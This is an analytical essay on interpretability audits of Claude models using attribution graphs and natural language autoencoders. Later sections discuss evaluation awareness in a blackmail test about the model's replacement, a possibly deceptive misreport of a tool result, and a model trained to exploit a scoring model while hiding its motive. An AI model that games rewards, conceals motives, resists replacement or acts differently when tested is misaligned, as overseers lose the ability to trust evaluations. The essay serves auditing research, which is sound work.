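Single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt strengthen or weaken each other and the final answer. They removed the less important features and grouped the rest by hand under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".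 The graph also has a shortcut that bypasses "Texas".

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. They had settled the labels and groups before they measured the results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives completions that aren't capitals |
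| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California", taken from a similar prompt about Oakland | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative because almost any disturbance might stop the model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". The original model can evidently use these activations to get from a state to its capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the usual answer comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

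The explanation still depends partly on the substitute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, that their largest substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding easy ones. To study a single prompt, they correct the substitute's errors and copy the attention weights from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but may use a different mechanism. Because the attention weights are copied, the graph can't explain why the model attended where it did.

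The interventions reduce this dependence without removing it. The researchers hold the earlier layers at values they choose, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's final output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld treat the Dallas test as the best standard available but point out that the features the researchers changed still belong to the substitute. "Texas" is a label for a group of those features, and the original model's computation may be divided differently.

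### The planned rhyme

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The system card Anthropic released with the model calls the verbalizer an "activation oracle". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later retold two of the audit's cases and added a third, the couplet in which they changed a rabbit to a mouse.

Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The NLA's description of the same point in Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read as a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". The system card, discussing a similar description of the same line break, concludes only that the model sees the text as a children's rhyme about a rabbit. The description fits both readings, since a model can expect a poem to be about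 a rabbit without planning its last word.

To check, they steered the model towards "mouse", which worked about half the time. But they acknowledge that the steering may have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

The evidence against this alternative is better for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature at one position at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break, whereas a general push towards "green" should have worked at other positions too. With Opus, the researchers steered only at the line break. Replacing the activation outright consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had found the plan, but had no effect in Opus. The plan in Opus may lie in another layer or be spread over several tokens.

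### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote at night about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. The verbalizer's output already mentioned Russian at "next", several words before "vodka", so "vodka" could not have been the first cue. At "sitting", the output described broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. The auditors concluded that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker.

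The researchers checked their interpretation in several ways. A sparse autoencoder feature that promotes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" was also active at "next". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions named the correct language long before the reply and rarely named other foreign languages.

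Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language. They later found such data. This finding makes the case the strongest of the three, because the search could have failed and its result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation. The feature for Russia is weaker support, since it is also read from the model's activations and so can't show how the model uses them.

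Even so, the data fit more than one account of the activation. They would have taught the model to associate traces of translation with a reply language. A state that stood for "translated from Russian" or "reply in Russian" would explain everything the auditors saw, without any assumption about who the user was. Finding the data also doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour, but retraining the model without them would test whether they did.

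### The misreported tool result

In the third case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. Under its instructions, the user couldn't see tool results, and the model had to report them accurately. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the auditors considered whether the model meant to deceive. An attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that this answer influenced its reply more than the tool's result did. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had given the wrong report. When the auditors had the model write the user's next message, it produced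 questions such as whether the output was really 491. They concluded that the model had reused its own answer and noticed the mismatch afterwards.

As in the Dallas test, researchers could suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model then reports 492. Until someone does this, the graph remains a well-supported hypothesis. The mentions of deception may also mean only that the model represents a false report as false, as it would if someone else had written it, without representing itself as deceitful.

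The two accounts also give the events in a different order. In the system card, the graph comes first, and the verbalizer then supports part of the conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the case to illustrate a workflow in which NLAs suggest a hypothesis and more demanding methods test it. Both tools point to the same explanation, but the case is poor evidence that an auditor with only the verbalizer would have reached it.

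### Rules for reading descriptions

Based on such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend that auditors read descriptions for their themes, give more weight to a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens, and corroborate a reading by another method before drawing a conclusion. Auditors can also check any claim about the input against the input itself.

The first two rules rest on error rates measured only for claims about the text. Nobody has measured whether recurring claims about a model's plans or reasons are also more reliable. Recurrence can also mislead, because the same verbalizer writes all the descriptions and may repeat a mistake. The count of language names in the Russian case was more convincing than repetition alone because the auditors also counted the languages that should not have appeared.

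Auditors can lose evidence if they discard every detail that is missing from the text. The system card describes a prompt about animal welfare, formatted like the prompts in a 2024 experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, tells a model to dismiss the subject. Neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned the company, but the verbalizer's output did, and it also repeatedly mentioned December 2024, the month the experiment was published. These details were evidence that the model connected the prompt with that experiment.

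Auditors' rules, such as trusting themes over isolated details, are closer to a historian's rules for weighing sources than to a decoding key. The verbalizer translates an activation into a claim, and auditors use the rules only to judge how far to trust that claim. Like a historian's rules, they can improve with experience. Auditors may share these rules, but they aren't a convention, because trusting isolated details over themes would not have worked equally well, and the verbalizer's style doesn't depend on an expectation that auditors will follow them.

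Šekrst and Geld accept the advice to corroborate readings but argue that it works best where auditors need it least. Other methods can find traces of a planned rhyme or a switch of language, but there may be no independent record for checking a reading of a hidden objective in a real model.

### When a model "believes" it is being tested

Developers test a model's safety in staged situations, and a good result means less if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In one such test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. The model chose not to blackmail him in one transcript, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

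To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens from each response. A language model then judged whether each description referred to an evaluation, and one positive judgement was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. They admit that this threshold is arbitrary, and it makes false alarms costly. If 1 per cent of descriptions were flagged wrongly and independently, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

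1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or nearly 40 per cent. Actual false alarms must be much rarer, because the method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Anthropic's coding assistant.

The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure reached 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations.

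Since nobody can observe the belief directly, the researchers also changed conditions that should affect it. They steered the model with a vector made by comparing a prompt that says the model is being tested with a matched control. On all six evaluations, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite test prompts to look more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. With the rewritten prompts, the measure fell or stayed the same on eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

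Together these results are good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing an artificial prompt, or a benchmark's format, would respond in the same way. One description that counted as aware supports their objection, since its only content is that the text is consistent with the format of a known benchmark. A person can recognise an old exam paper without believing that she is sitting the exam. Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone can apparently trigger the measure.

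The steering experiment doesn't show whether the state represents a belief about the model's own situation, because the vector adds content about testing and the verbalizer then reports that content. A better test would separate the prompt's format from the situation. For example, a student might paste an old benchmark question into an ordinary chat, or a plain request might come with convincing evidence that it is a test. If the state represents such a belief, it should follow the situation in both cases. It should also affect the model's behavior in ways that make sense for a system that believes it is being observed.

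Failing to find awareness isn't conclusive either. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion. These misses also weaken the inference drawn in the tool case from the absence of deception in earlier descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

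The researchers are less cautious about a toy experiment in which the system prompt rewards even numbers and the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The researchers take this as evidence of a "latent belief" about the situation. This edit avoids the difficulty with "mouse" because it doesn't name the desired answer. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the model may respond to the added vector much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the company's public interface.

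### "Thoughts" in the announcement

Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and wrote that activations encode Claude's thoughts. It also wrote that the new method, unlike earlier ones, "does speak for itself—literally". If that were true, readers would hardly need rules for interpreting the method's output.

Smaller differences in wording also matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the malformed training data corroborated their hypothesis about the replies in Russian, while the announcement says the data caused them. The paper describes the evaluation measure and the model's belief as "directionally related", whereas a caption in the announcement says a description "reveals its suspicions".

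Šekrst and Geld draw a slightly too sharp contrast between a careful paper and a careless announcement. The paper's abstract already describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and the announcement warns that descriptions can be wrong and that claims about internal reasoning are harder to verify than claims about the text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for Neuronpedia's users, also promise a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English", then warn about invented details and ask for better tests. Most readers will remember the headline rather than the caveats. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence.

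### How often do readings fail?

Case reports can show that a reading was right on one occasion, but not how often such readings are right. An auditor who checks 30 readings and confirms three could publish the same three cases as one who checks only three and confirms them all. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about how often their method worked. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The failed replacement in Opus and the toy experiment that didn't replicate are useful for the same reason, although both are in an appendix.

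To estimate a failure rate, researchers need to know the right answer in each case and count every attempt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in a scoring model, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide its motive. An AI agent had to discover the motive. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

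That is a clear improvement, but most of the investigations still failed. The figures don't measure how often individual readings were wrong, because an agent can read a description correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, or never look at the right token. The content of the descriptions also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring model, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers could choose the better layer because earlier work on the same model had found the relevant feature there.
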